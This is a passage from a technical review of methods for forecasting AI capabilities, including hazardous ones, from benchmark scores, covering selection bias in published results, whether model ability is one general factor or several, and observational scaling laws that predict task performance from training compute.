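| D = 3.5, α = 6 | 0.6% | 14% | 82% |
| D = 4.0, α = 4 | 0.5% | 4% | 27% |
| D = 5.3, α = 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% |

If the tasks are independent, each version gives the current model a 74–80% chance of solving none of them. A score of zero is therefore not enough to identify the right version, and weaker models would score zero on all three. Yet in two years, models would solve most of one version and almost none of another. The zeros rule out an easy test but leave D and α almost undetermined.

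Analysts can narrow this range by assuming that slopes are spread in a similar way across benchmarks, as Epoch AI's Bayesian model does. This makes extreme slopes less plausible, but a typical slope is still consistent with a wide range of difficulties. Partial credit for intermediate steps would help more, if current models can complete some of them.

The treatment of zeros also affects the estimate. The Bayesian model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. The title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, describes the problem for perfect scores. The formula is symmetrical, so scores of zero should cause the same problem. If every model scores zero on a test, the test's estimated difficulty would depend partly on Epoch AI's choice of 0.1%.

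Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This protects the capability estimates from models with only extreme scores, but it does not address benchmarks on which all the scores are extreme.

### When gaps are not random

Filling gaps from the surrounding scores works best if the gaps are unrelated to the missing values. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the observed data. AI benchmark tables probably fit that description, because developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and can easily leave out disappointing scores.

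James Heckman, an economist, worked out the size of this error in the 1970s. Under his model, the published scores are on average too high by

bias = ρ × s × λ

where s is the standard deviation of the part of the score that the analyst's formula does not explain. The correlation ρ shows how closely that unexplained part is tied to the decision to publish. The value of λ depends on the share of scores that developers publish. It is 0.8 if they publish half of them and about 1.75 if they publish a tenth. Suppose s is ten points and developers publish exactly those scores that beat the formula's prediction. Then ρ is 1, λ is 0.8 and the published scores are eight points too high. If ρ is 0.5, they are four points too high.

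For hazardous capabilities, even the direction of the bias from selective publication is uncertain. A developer that sells security software has a reason to publish a high hacking score, which would make a forecast of hacking skill too high. A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards may prefer to publish a low score or nothing, which would make the forecast too low.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) simulated data in which a hidden factor influenced both the outcome and the chance of observing it. In the regions with few observations, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 64% of the time. The usual remedy, giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are rarely observed, reduced this to 43% because the few observed cases in those regions were also the most unusual. With a version of Heckman's correction, the intervals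 contained the true value 89% of the time.

However, the correction needs an instrument, something that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself. Without one, coverage in the simulation was 40%. Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments for benchmark tables, but has not tested them. When Howe applied the correction to public tables without an instrument, 8 of 13 fits gave a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The other estimates varied in sign. So there is currently no reliable correction for selection bias in public tables.

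Ho and colleagues tested for selective reporting more directly. They estimated models' capabilities separately on two groups of recent benchmarks: those for which at least one leading developer had published a score, and those that no leading developer had reported. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which equals two to three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, with p-values averaging 0.22. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 9 and 10 benchmarks in the two groups, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

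Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own tests and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. However, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, notes that the ECI keeps only each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings. The highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, so this favours models that people have tested in many configurations.

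Tests on held-out scores do not reveal selection bias, because analysts can hold out only published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, most of them from developers' own materials. They predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only scores from older models and five known scores for each new one. The median error was 4.83 points. That error is small, but it was measured on results that developers chose to publish, from benchmarks they chose to run. It could differ for a biology test that a developer ran and kept private.

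### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

Researchers can avoid selective reporting by running every test on every model themselves. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues did this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), using 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding and specialist knowledge. They used the complete results to test how few answers from a new model are needed to predict its other results.

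In each of 20 rounds, the researchers picked 55 models at random to train the predictor and kept 10 for testing. They also divided the tasks into two groups. Each test model answered a few items from the first group, chosen one at a time based on its earlier answers. From those answers, the predictor estimated a general ability and a few narrower ones, then used them to predict the model's scores on tasks in the second group. The average error across 112 held-out tasks was less than 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 points after 128. Choosing items partly for how few tokens (word fragments) a model had to read and write reduced the total needed to reach the 7-point level from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

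The held-out tasks were new only to the test model. All 55 training models had answered every item in them, so the predictor already had good estimates of the items' difficulty and discrimination. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) calls this kind of problem "score matrix completion". The target model has no answers on the target task, so its score must be predicted from its answers to other tasks and other models' answers to the target task. The result supports skipping a widely used test for one more model, but it does not address tests that few models have taken or that every model has failed.

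The test models were also drawn at random from the same collection as the training models, so the experiment did not test whether a predictor trained on older models would work on a stronger generation. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of the main analysis, though a small additional analysis suggested that the method works for them too. An average error of 7 points may also be too large for predicting a rare dangerous ability. It matters little for a forecast of 60%, but it could hide a rise from 1% to 8% on a test of working exploits.

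### Anthropic's internal index

Developers have many results that outsiders never see. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which it built by adapting Epoch AI's code. Most of its roughly 300 models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal. Anthropic counts different settings of the same model, such as with and without written reasoning, as separate models.

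A small number of shared tests and models connect Anthropic's models to the outside models, much as A and Z were connected in the invented example. Anthropic calls this link sparse and warns that its own values are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Errors in a few of the linking scores could shift all of Anthropic's models relative to the outside models, but they would matter less for comparisons among Anthropic's own models, which share many internal tests.

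Anthropic uses the index to check whether its models are improving faster than before. It fits one straight line to the earlier frontier models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break between the lines. Every value in that range suggests faster progress, but the range is too wide to determine how much faster. The index also can't identify the cause, which Anthropic attributed to human research after interviewing the people involved.

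To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also repeated the analysis as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Refitting on random subsets shows only part of this uncertainty, because each subset comes from benchmarks Anthropic already tracks.

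Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic warns that the supply of harder ones is a bottleneck. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the testing organisation METR, reports a similar difficulty with abilities used in AI research. This shortage affects hazard forecasts because the strongest models are the most likely to have a new dangerous capability, and their C is the least certain.

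## Whether model ability is one trait or several

The ECI gives each model a single number, which a forecaster can use to predict a dangerous capability only if that capability rises and falls with it. If one trait drives nearly all of a model's scores, results in mathematics and coding are enough to estimate its skill in virology fairly well, but if models have many separate abilities, even hundreds of such results may be little help. Psychologists have argued over the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

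### Finding traits in a table of scores

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. The analyst first rescales every test to the same average and spread, so that tests with larger numbers don't dominate. If the models that do well on one test do well on all of them, this weighted sum is close to a plain average. PCA then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and repeats this until no variation is left. These weighted sums are called components. Observational scaling laws, which predict complex abilities from standard benchmarks, use a few of them.

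Factor analysis assumes that each score is the sum of a part due to shared traits, called factors, and a part specific to that test. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the two are linked, and the analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations between tests.

Suppose there are three tests and every pair correlates at 0.7. The first principal component then accounts for 80% of the variation. A factor analysis with one factor gives each test a loading of about 0.84, the square root of 0.7, and the factor accounts for 70%. The PCA figure is higher because the component includes some of the variation unique to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

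Analysts often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They run the same calculation on tables of random numbers of the same size and keep only the factors that are larger than those the random tables usually produce. When there are few models, random tables produce fairly large factors, so a real trait that affects only one or two tests can easily fail this check.

### What ordinary tests reveal about a hazardous score

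A score on a hazardous test can be written as

hazardous score = loading × general factor + domain-specific factor + noise

The general factor is the one trait that accounts for most of the shared variation in models' scores. The domain-specific factor is variation in scores within one domain, such as virology, that the general factor does not explain. Noise is variation from luck and the quirks of the particular test.

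Take an invented test on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The loading is 0.8, and the domain-specific factor and the noise have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.33. A new model is two standard deviations above average on the general factor, so the best prediction of its hazardous score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. How far off this is likely to be depends on what else the analyst knows:

| What the analyst knows about the model | Typical error of the prediction |
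|---|---|
| General factor, with a standard error of 0.2 | 0.62 |
| General factor exactly | 0.60 |
| General factor exactly, and one test that shares the domain-specific factor | 0.43 |
| General factor exactly, and two such tests | 0.39 |
| Both factors exactly | 0.33 |

More mathematics tests would reduce the error from 0.62 to 0.60 at best. A single test from the right domain would reduce it far more, because only tests from that domain provide information about the second term. With an error of 0.60, the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.8, or from slightly above the average model to far above it.

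It is not always obvious which tests share a domain-specific factor. A virology quiz and a virus-protocol test probably share some knowledge, but only the protocol test requires planning and troubleshooting. Training choices can also change the domain-specific factor. For example, removing hazardous texts from the training data may lower this factor while hardly affecting the general one.

The equation also needs a value for the loading, which the analyst estimates from models that have taken the hazardous test. If all of them failed, their scores don't vary and the loading cannot be estimated. The ADeLe Team, researchers who propose a different way to measure AI abilities, point out that factor analysis cannot find an ability that nearly all models of a generation have or nearly all lack. A study that finds only one factor is therefore no evidence that a new dangerous ability will follow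 that factor when it appears.

### The evidence for a general factor

The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together they explained 82% of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single trait. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the fit was poor, at 0.70 on a standard index where analysts usually want at least 0.95.

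Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, so some of the correlation may come from their shared format and source. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises the further problem that factors like these may partly reflect model size.

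Newer data also have one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. For forecasters, a test from another field is therefore nearly as informative as one from the same field. However, Epoch AI's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the result does not establish that tests of virology or chemical synthesis would correlate as strongly.

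In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also applied PCA to the scores behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was borderline significant under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

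Claudiness matters for forecasting because it distinguishes between developers as well as between subjects. An analyst who uses OpenAI's models to estimate the link between general ability and hacking ability could be systematically wrong about Anthropic's models, even those with the same ECI.

A factor too weak to pass parallel analysis may still be useful for prediction. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested this on 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tool use. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variation, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. Zhu then withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors extracted from them.

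For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation in the withheld scores and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant, and it was similar for the eight other benchmarks. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. When Zhu withheld one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Withholding all four at once, which Zhu did not try, would have been closer to predicting a hazardous domain in which nobody has run any test.

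### Why correlations shrink among frontier models

The correlation between test scores depends on how much the models differ, and the models in these studies differ widely. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The correlation falls in a narrower group of models, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

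Suppose that general ability and a hazardous score correlate at 0.9 across all models, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. Ability then accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance in the score, and everything else accounts for 0.19. Now keep only the frontier models, and suppose their abilities spread 30% as widely. The variance due to ability drops to 0.81 × 0.3² = 0.073, while the other 0.19 is unchanged. The correlation is now

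r = √(0.073 / (0.073 + 0.19)) ≈ 0.53

If the scores are normally distributed, the model with higher ability also scores higher on the hazardous test in 86% of random pairs from the full group and 68% of random pairs of frontier models, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Analysts have only test scores, which measure ability imperfectly, so the drop can be steeper. Two tests that each correlate at 0.9 with ability, and share nothing else, correlate with each other at 0.81 across all models and at 0.28 in the frontier group.

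However, the forecast error is √0.19, or about 0.44, in both groups. That is small compared with the distance between GPT-2 XL and a current model, but larger than the 0.27 that differences in ability contribute among the frontier models. A general index may therefore be quite good at estimating when models will reach a dangerous level, but poor at identifying which of three leading models is the most dangerous today. A developer that skips a biology test because a competitor's model with the same ECI passed safely is relying on the index to compare current models, which is the weaker of its two uses.

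Real leaderboards show a similar pattern. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated an effective number of dimensions for 295 models on 12 benchmarks. This number can range from 1, if one component accounts for all the variation, to 12, if all components are equally large. It was 2.1 for all the models and 4.8 for the top half. Wang also split the benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, a different model ranked first on each set.

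Removing the weaker half of the models shrinks the general factor but not the noise, and noise counts as extra dimensions. The rise from 2.1 to 4.8 therefore does not necessarily mean that stronger models have more separate abilities. The pattern also reversed on a more varied set of 31 benchmarks and 49 models, where the effective number of dimensions was 7.1 for all models and 5.7 for the better ones.

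It is harder to tell whether the general factor is weakening over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the earlier group had only eight models, and the later group had four, which is too few to support a conclusion about the structure of four tests.

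Krakauer's other analysis, on 19 models, is more informative because it removed the steady rise in scores over time, comparing each model only with what was normal for its release date. The first component still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the leading factor's share fell from 75% to 60%, although with 96 configurations the size of that drop was very uncertain. So a model that is unusually good for its date on one test tends to be unusually good on others, which means the general factor reflects more than release date.

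### Models with several traits

Item response theory can handle more than one trait. A common two-trait version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each, and a larger d makes the item harder. This version assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other, which may be wrong for some dangerous tasks. For example, a person who needs both a working protocol and a way to obtain the materials gains little from an excellent protocol alone.

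*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, fits a statistical model with several traits to the answers of 100 open-weight AI models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was for. It produced two main traits, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety (how reliably a model refuses harmful requests).

One of the benchmarks was WMDP, which covers chemistry and hacking as well as the biology in WMDP-Bio. Ai2 likewise counted correct answers as unsafe, so models that knew more of the dangerous facts scored lower. WMDP scores correlated with general reasoning at −0.89, which means that models that reasoned better tended to know more of those facts. The scores had no significant correlation with safety, that is, with whether models refused harmful requests.

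This is among the best evidence that a general trait can predict hazardous knowledge. But the 100 models varied widely in ability, and by the range-restriction formula, a correlation of 0.89 would drop to about 0.5 in a group with 30% of the spread. All of the models date from March 2025 or earlier. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about facts, and scores on these are likely to follow general knowledge more closely than practical skills do.

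The number of traits found also depends on which benchmarks the analyst includes. Ten of Ai2's 16 benchmarks tested safety, so a safety trait was likely to appear. A separate virology trait was very unlikely, because almost nothing in the set would have distinguished it from general science ability. When predicting whether a model would answer a withheld question correctly, BenchMIRT was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on that benchmark. But the average was slightly better for ranking whole models.

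Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, took a different approach. Their latent space item response model (LSIRM) places models and items on a shared two-dimensional map:

log-odds of success = model's overall ability + item's easiness − distance between model and item

Two models with the same overall ability can be good at different items because each is close to different parts of the map. The researchers fitted the map to results from 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models differed by only seven total correct answers, yet one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

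Much of the map reflected a tendency of some models to do better when a particular answer was correct, rather than skill. On a navigation task, the items formed two clusters, the 145 whose correct answer was "No" and the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Luo and colleagues estimated how much this tendency contributed to each model's score and removed that contribution. Two models whose totals had differed by 14 answers then moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. The clustering was stronger when the evaluator scored answer letters such as A and B than when it scored the full text of the options. An analyst who found a second trait in a multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge would have to rule out this tendency as the cause before calling the trait a domain-specific ability.

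Adding traits also requires more data. In one extension of the ECI to four traits, the analysts had only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of traits until they added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on its predecessor. The resulting traits corresponded to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions fell under scientific knowledge, with ordinary science and advanced mathematics, which fits Ai2's result.

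A simpler way to estimate a domain-specific factor is to compare two single-trait scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from one domain's benchmarks. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These domain scores cannot be used to tell whether a whole domain is improving faster than the rest, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. The general index also has almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a version for hacking. Measuring how far a model's hacking skill departs from its general ability still requires hacking tests.

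### Deep and contingent explanations

Factor analysis can show that scores rise together, but not why. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers do all of this work at once because customers want models that do everything.

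A general factor can arise even if no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued this about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are thousands of small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random 73% of them. Any two tests then share many skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.73, the median correlation that Epoch AI found.

The two worlds lead to different forecasts for capabilities that nobody trains for. In the deep world, these capabilities rise with all the others, so the general factor predicts them about as well as it predicts trained ones. In the contingent world, benchmark scores are correlated because developers worked to improve each area. They did no such work on an untrained capability, so a forecast based on the general factor would be too high. The forecast could later become too low if a developer started training on that domain, because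 the domain-specific factor would jump while the general factor hardly moved.

The case for the deep explanation rests on improvements that developers did not seek. Early language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they outperformed systems built for individual language tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives newer examples. Models have improved at puzzles from a game whose identity Epoch AI keeps secret and that developers probably did not train on. They also build large programs nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Mythos Preview's untrained hacking skill is an example from a hazardous domain.

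Developers' spending gives some support to the contingent explanation. They buy specialised data and build practice environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if improving one ability improved all the others. Claudiness also supports it, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and autonomous work, and its models became excellent at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this only weak evidence. The spending is ambiguous too, because a developer might buy data for one industry and find that it helps with others.

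Model ability is probably somewhere between one trait and several, and the answer may differ by capability. Exploits are programs, so training in programming should improve exploit writing either way. Growing a virus in a laboratory has less in common with the tasks that developers train on, so a forecast for it depends more heavily on ability being one trait.

Epoch AI proposes a test that could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, with no related material in the training data, and check whether its scores follow the general component. If the deep explanation is right, they should follow it about as closely as other benchmarks do. If the contingent one is right, the scores should stay flat as general ability rises, or depend mainly on which developer trained on something similar. The secret game is a small version of this test,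 and its result favours the deep explanation.

A larger version would be difficult to run. Outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure that a benchmark is unlike what the models were trained on. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract more attention, which would make the contingent explanation look better than it should. If all the models were from the frontier, range restriction could produce a weak correlation even in the deep world. Models released over many years could show a strong correlation even in a contingent world, because later models have had more training of every kind. A fair test would include models of very different ability released at about the same time.

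Developers could test this more directly by giving one copy of a model extra training in a subject such as software engineering, then comparing it with an unmodified copy on distant subjects. The hardest cases would be tasks whose results a computer cannot easily check, which include much of the practical work in building a biological weapon. Epoch AI considers it unclear how well training carries over to such tasks.

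## Predicting ability from model size and training compute

Benchmark scores can reveal a model's traits only once the model exists. For a planned model, the forecaster has to infer those traits from its size and training compute. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Compute follows roughly from size and data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

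### Smooth laws and sudden abilities

The first scaling laws for language models, from around 2020, described pretraining loss. As compute C grows, the loss L falls along a smooth curve:

L = c / C^γ + h

The constant h is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and c and γ come from fitting the curve to models of several sizes. If γ were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the loss above h. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

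Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a single dangerous skill contributes almost nothing to it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones, so testing small models gives no warning of them. In one of their examples, which Kearns recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, models failed at modular arithmetic until training compute passed about 10²² operations, and then accuracy suddenly began to rise.

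Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric can create such jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps, the steps succeed or fail independently, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
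| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Models could improve steadily at a skill for years while their test scores stayed near zero and then jumped. Grading with partial credit would show the steady improvement instead of a jump.

For hazardous capabilities, this reply is only partly reassuring. An exploit that fails at one step doesn't work, so the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of harm, and that score does rise abruptly. Forecasters can still extrapolate the success rate per step and convert it to a rate for the whole task, but the conversion magnifies errors. For a task with ten independent steps, a forecast of 90% per step when the true rate is 95% gives 35% for the whole task instead of 60%.

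Some jumps may also come from testing too few models. If a study tests only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a step. More models would show the curve's shape, but few developers train more than a handful of sizes in one family, and models from different families are hard to compare by compute alone.

### The three equations of an observational scaling law

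Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled data from different model families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They assumed that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into a few general traits, but that the same traits lead to the same performance in every family.

The first equation connects the traits to ordinary benchmark scores:

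benchmark scores ≈ weights × traits

Ruan and colleagues found the weights by applying principal component analysis to data on 77 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, from 21 families. The standard benchmarks tested general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The researchers interpreted these three components as general, reasoning and programming ability. The percentages are high partly because the models varied so much in size, from 70 million to 180 billion parameters.

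The second equation connects the traits to compute within a family:

trait = θ × log(C) + ν

Within a model family, the trait rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. Each family has its own slope θ and starting level ν. For the first component, this line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family examined. It fit the second and third components less closely.

The third equation connects the traits to a complex task:

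score = h × σ(β₁ × trait 1 + β₂ × trait 2 + β₃ × trait 3 + α)

Here σ is again the logistic function, and h is a ceiling estimated at or near 1. The coefficients are the same for every family, so the analyst can fit one curve to all the models.

To make the results easier to read, the researchers converted each model's traits into the compute that a Llama-2 model would have needed to match them. In these units, their fitted formula for unscrambling words is

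log-odds of success = 2.00 × log₁₀(C / 10²¹) − 6.11

At Llama-2-7B's training compute (C = 8.4 × 10²²), this gives 9%. Ten times as much compute gives 44%, and a hundred times gives 85%.

The fitted slopes differ greatly between tasks. The last column below, calculated from these slopes, shows how much equivalent compute must grow for the score to rise from 10% to 90%. For the two agent benchmarks, in which a model acts over many rounds, the comparison is with the chat version of Llama-2.

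| Task | Rise in log-odds for ten times the compute | Growth in compute from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 6-fold |
| Questions in Persian | 2.32 | 78-fold |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 95-fold |
| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 160-fold |
| AgentBench | 1.00 | 25,000-fold |
| AgentBoard | 0.98 | 30,000-fold |

The two larger Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, differ 5.4-fold in training compute. If accuracy on a task rises as steeply with compute as it does on subtraction, one model in a family could fail most of the time and the next size up could nearly always succeed. Wei and colleagues had classed subtraction as emergent, and it would look emergent with three models per family. Scores on the agent benchmarks rise much more gradually, probably because each benchmark averages many tasks of different difficulty. Accuracy on a single hazardous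 task, such as exploiting one kind of vulnerability, could easily have a slope more like subtraction's.

### How far the predictions reached

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that were trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 others. The largest of these, Llama-3-70B, was trained with 75 times as much compute as Llama-2-7B. On the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the predictions were close, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from compute or model size alone were much worse.

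Some of this success depended on where the researchers set the cutoff for weaker models. Many of the 47 weaker models could already do the arithmetic nearly perfectly, so for those tasks the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value. On the questions in Persian, few weak models scored above chance, and the intervals around the forecast were wider. For converting words to phonetic symbols, the curve predicted that scores would rise but did not match how they rose. The researchers suggest that their benchmarks did not cover that skill well, and the same could happen with a specialised skill in biology or chemistry.

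For the agent benchmarks, the researchers held out the top tenth of the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. They predicted these models' scores accurately from models that scored more than ten points lower. The coding benchmark HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas. The accuracy was impressive in 2024, but it was shown on only a few predictions. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts followed the trend but were somewhat too low, which is the more dangerous error when forecasting a hazardous capability.

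The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, which has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama-3-70B. The formulas predicted performance well on the emergent tasks and reasonably well on school mathematics problems, although they were somewhat inaccurate when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They did not test the formulas on the agent benchmarks in this check.

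None of these tasks measured a hazardous capability. The agent benchmarks come closest, because hacking also requires programming and many steps in a row.

The predictions also used the stronger models' own benchmark scores, so they solve Task 2, predicting an untested ability of an existing model, and not Task 3, predicting the abilities of a model that nobody has trained. For Task 3, the forecaster has to estimate the traits from the second equation, using smaller models of the same family. Ruan and colleagues briefly tried the simpler method of predicting task scores directly from compute within one family, which typically required at least five models. Even then, for each of the two families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, the extrapolation was accurate on one task and poor on another.

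A developer with a new test of a hazardous ability could still use the method by testing only a few models. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while 16 models chosen at random did much worse. But at least some of the twelve would have to score above chance. When Ruan and colleagues added harder benchmarks, they left out those on which no open model yet did much better than guessing.

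The way testers prompt the models also changes the curve. On the school mathematics problems, the fitted formulas put the score of a model at Llama-2-7B's level at 6% with plain prompting and 17% when it reasons step by step. With ten times the compute, the scores rise to 17% and 61%. A developer who tried both prompts only on small models would conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds about ten points, when it would add 44 for the larger model.

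### Whether the main component is just size

Kearns objects to how the first equation extracts the traits. Principal component analysis treats all variation in scores as variation in ability, including variation caused by one test's confusing instructions or odd answer format. Kearns also argues that the first component is largely a proxy for model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything.

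Kearns's alternative is the structured capabilities model. It first puts the scores through the inverse of the logistic curve, then separates size, ability and test error:

trait = w × log(N) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × traits + test error

The remainder is the difference between a model's trait and that of a typical model of its size. The test error term accounts for the quirks of each test, so they distort the trait estimates less.

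Kearns compared the methods on 4,395 models and 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, withholding one subtask at a time. Each method estimated the models' traits from the other 18 subtasks. It then used the weakest 80% of models on the withheld subtask to fit the relationship between those traits and scores on that subtask, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The errors below are on the transformed scale, so they are not percentage points.

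| Predictor | Mean squared error, 19 subtasks | Without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 | 0.89 |

The structured model had lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but its advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the difference between their average errors came from one subtask, temporal sequences, which all three methods predicted badly. Kearns's model may be slightly better at prediction, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

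The gap between both methods and size alone is much larger, which suggests that the first component reflects more than size. In one typical fit, size explained only 53% of that component's variation. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the general factor but leaves a good deal unexplained. Total compute might explain more, because parameter count ignores how much text a model trained on.

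A component that partly reflects scale can still predict well, as long as the relation between scale and ability stays the same. That relation changes whenever developers find a better way to train models.

### Why compute predicts less across generations

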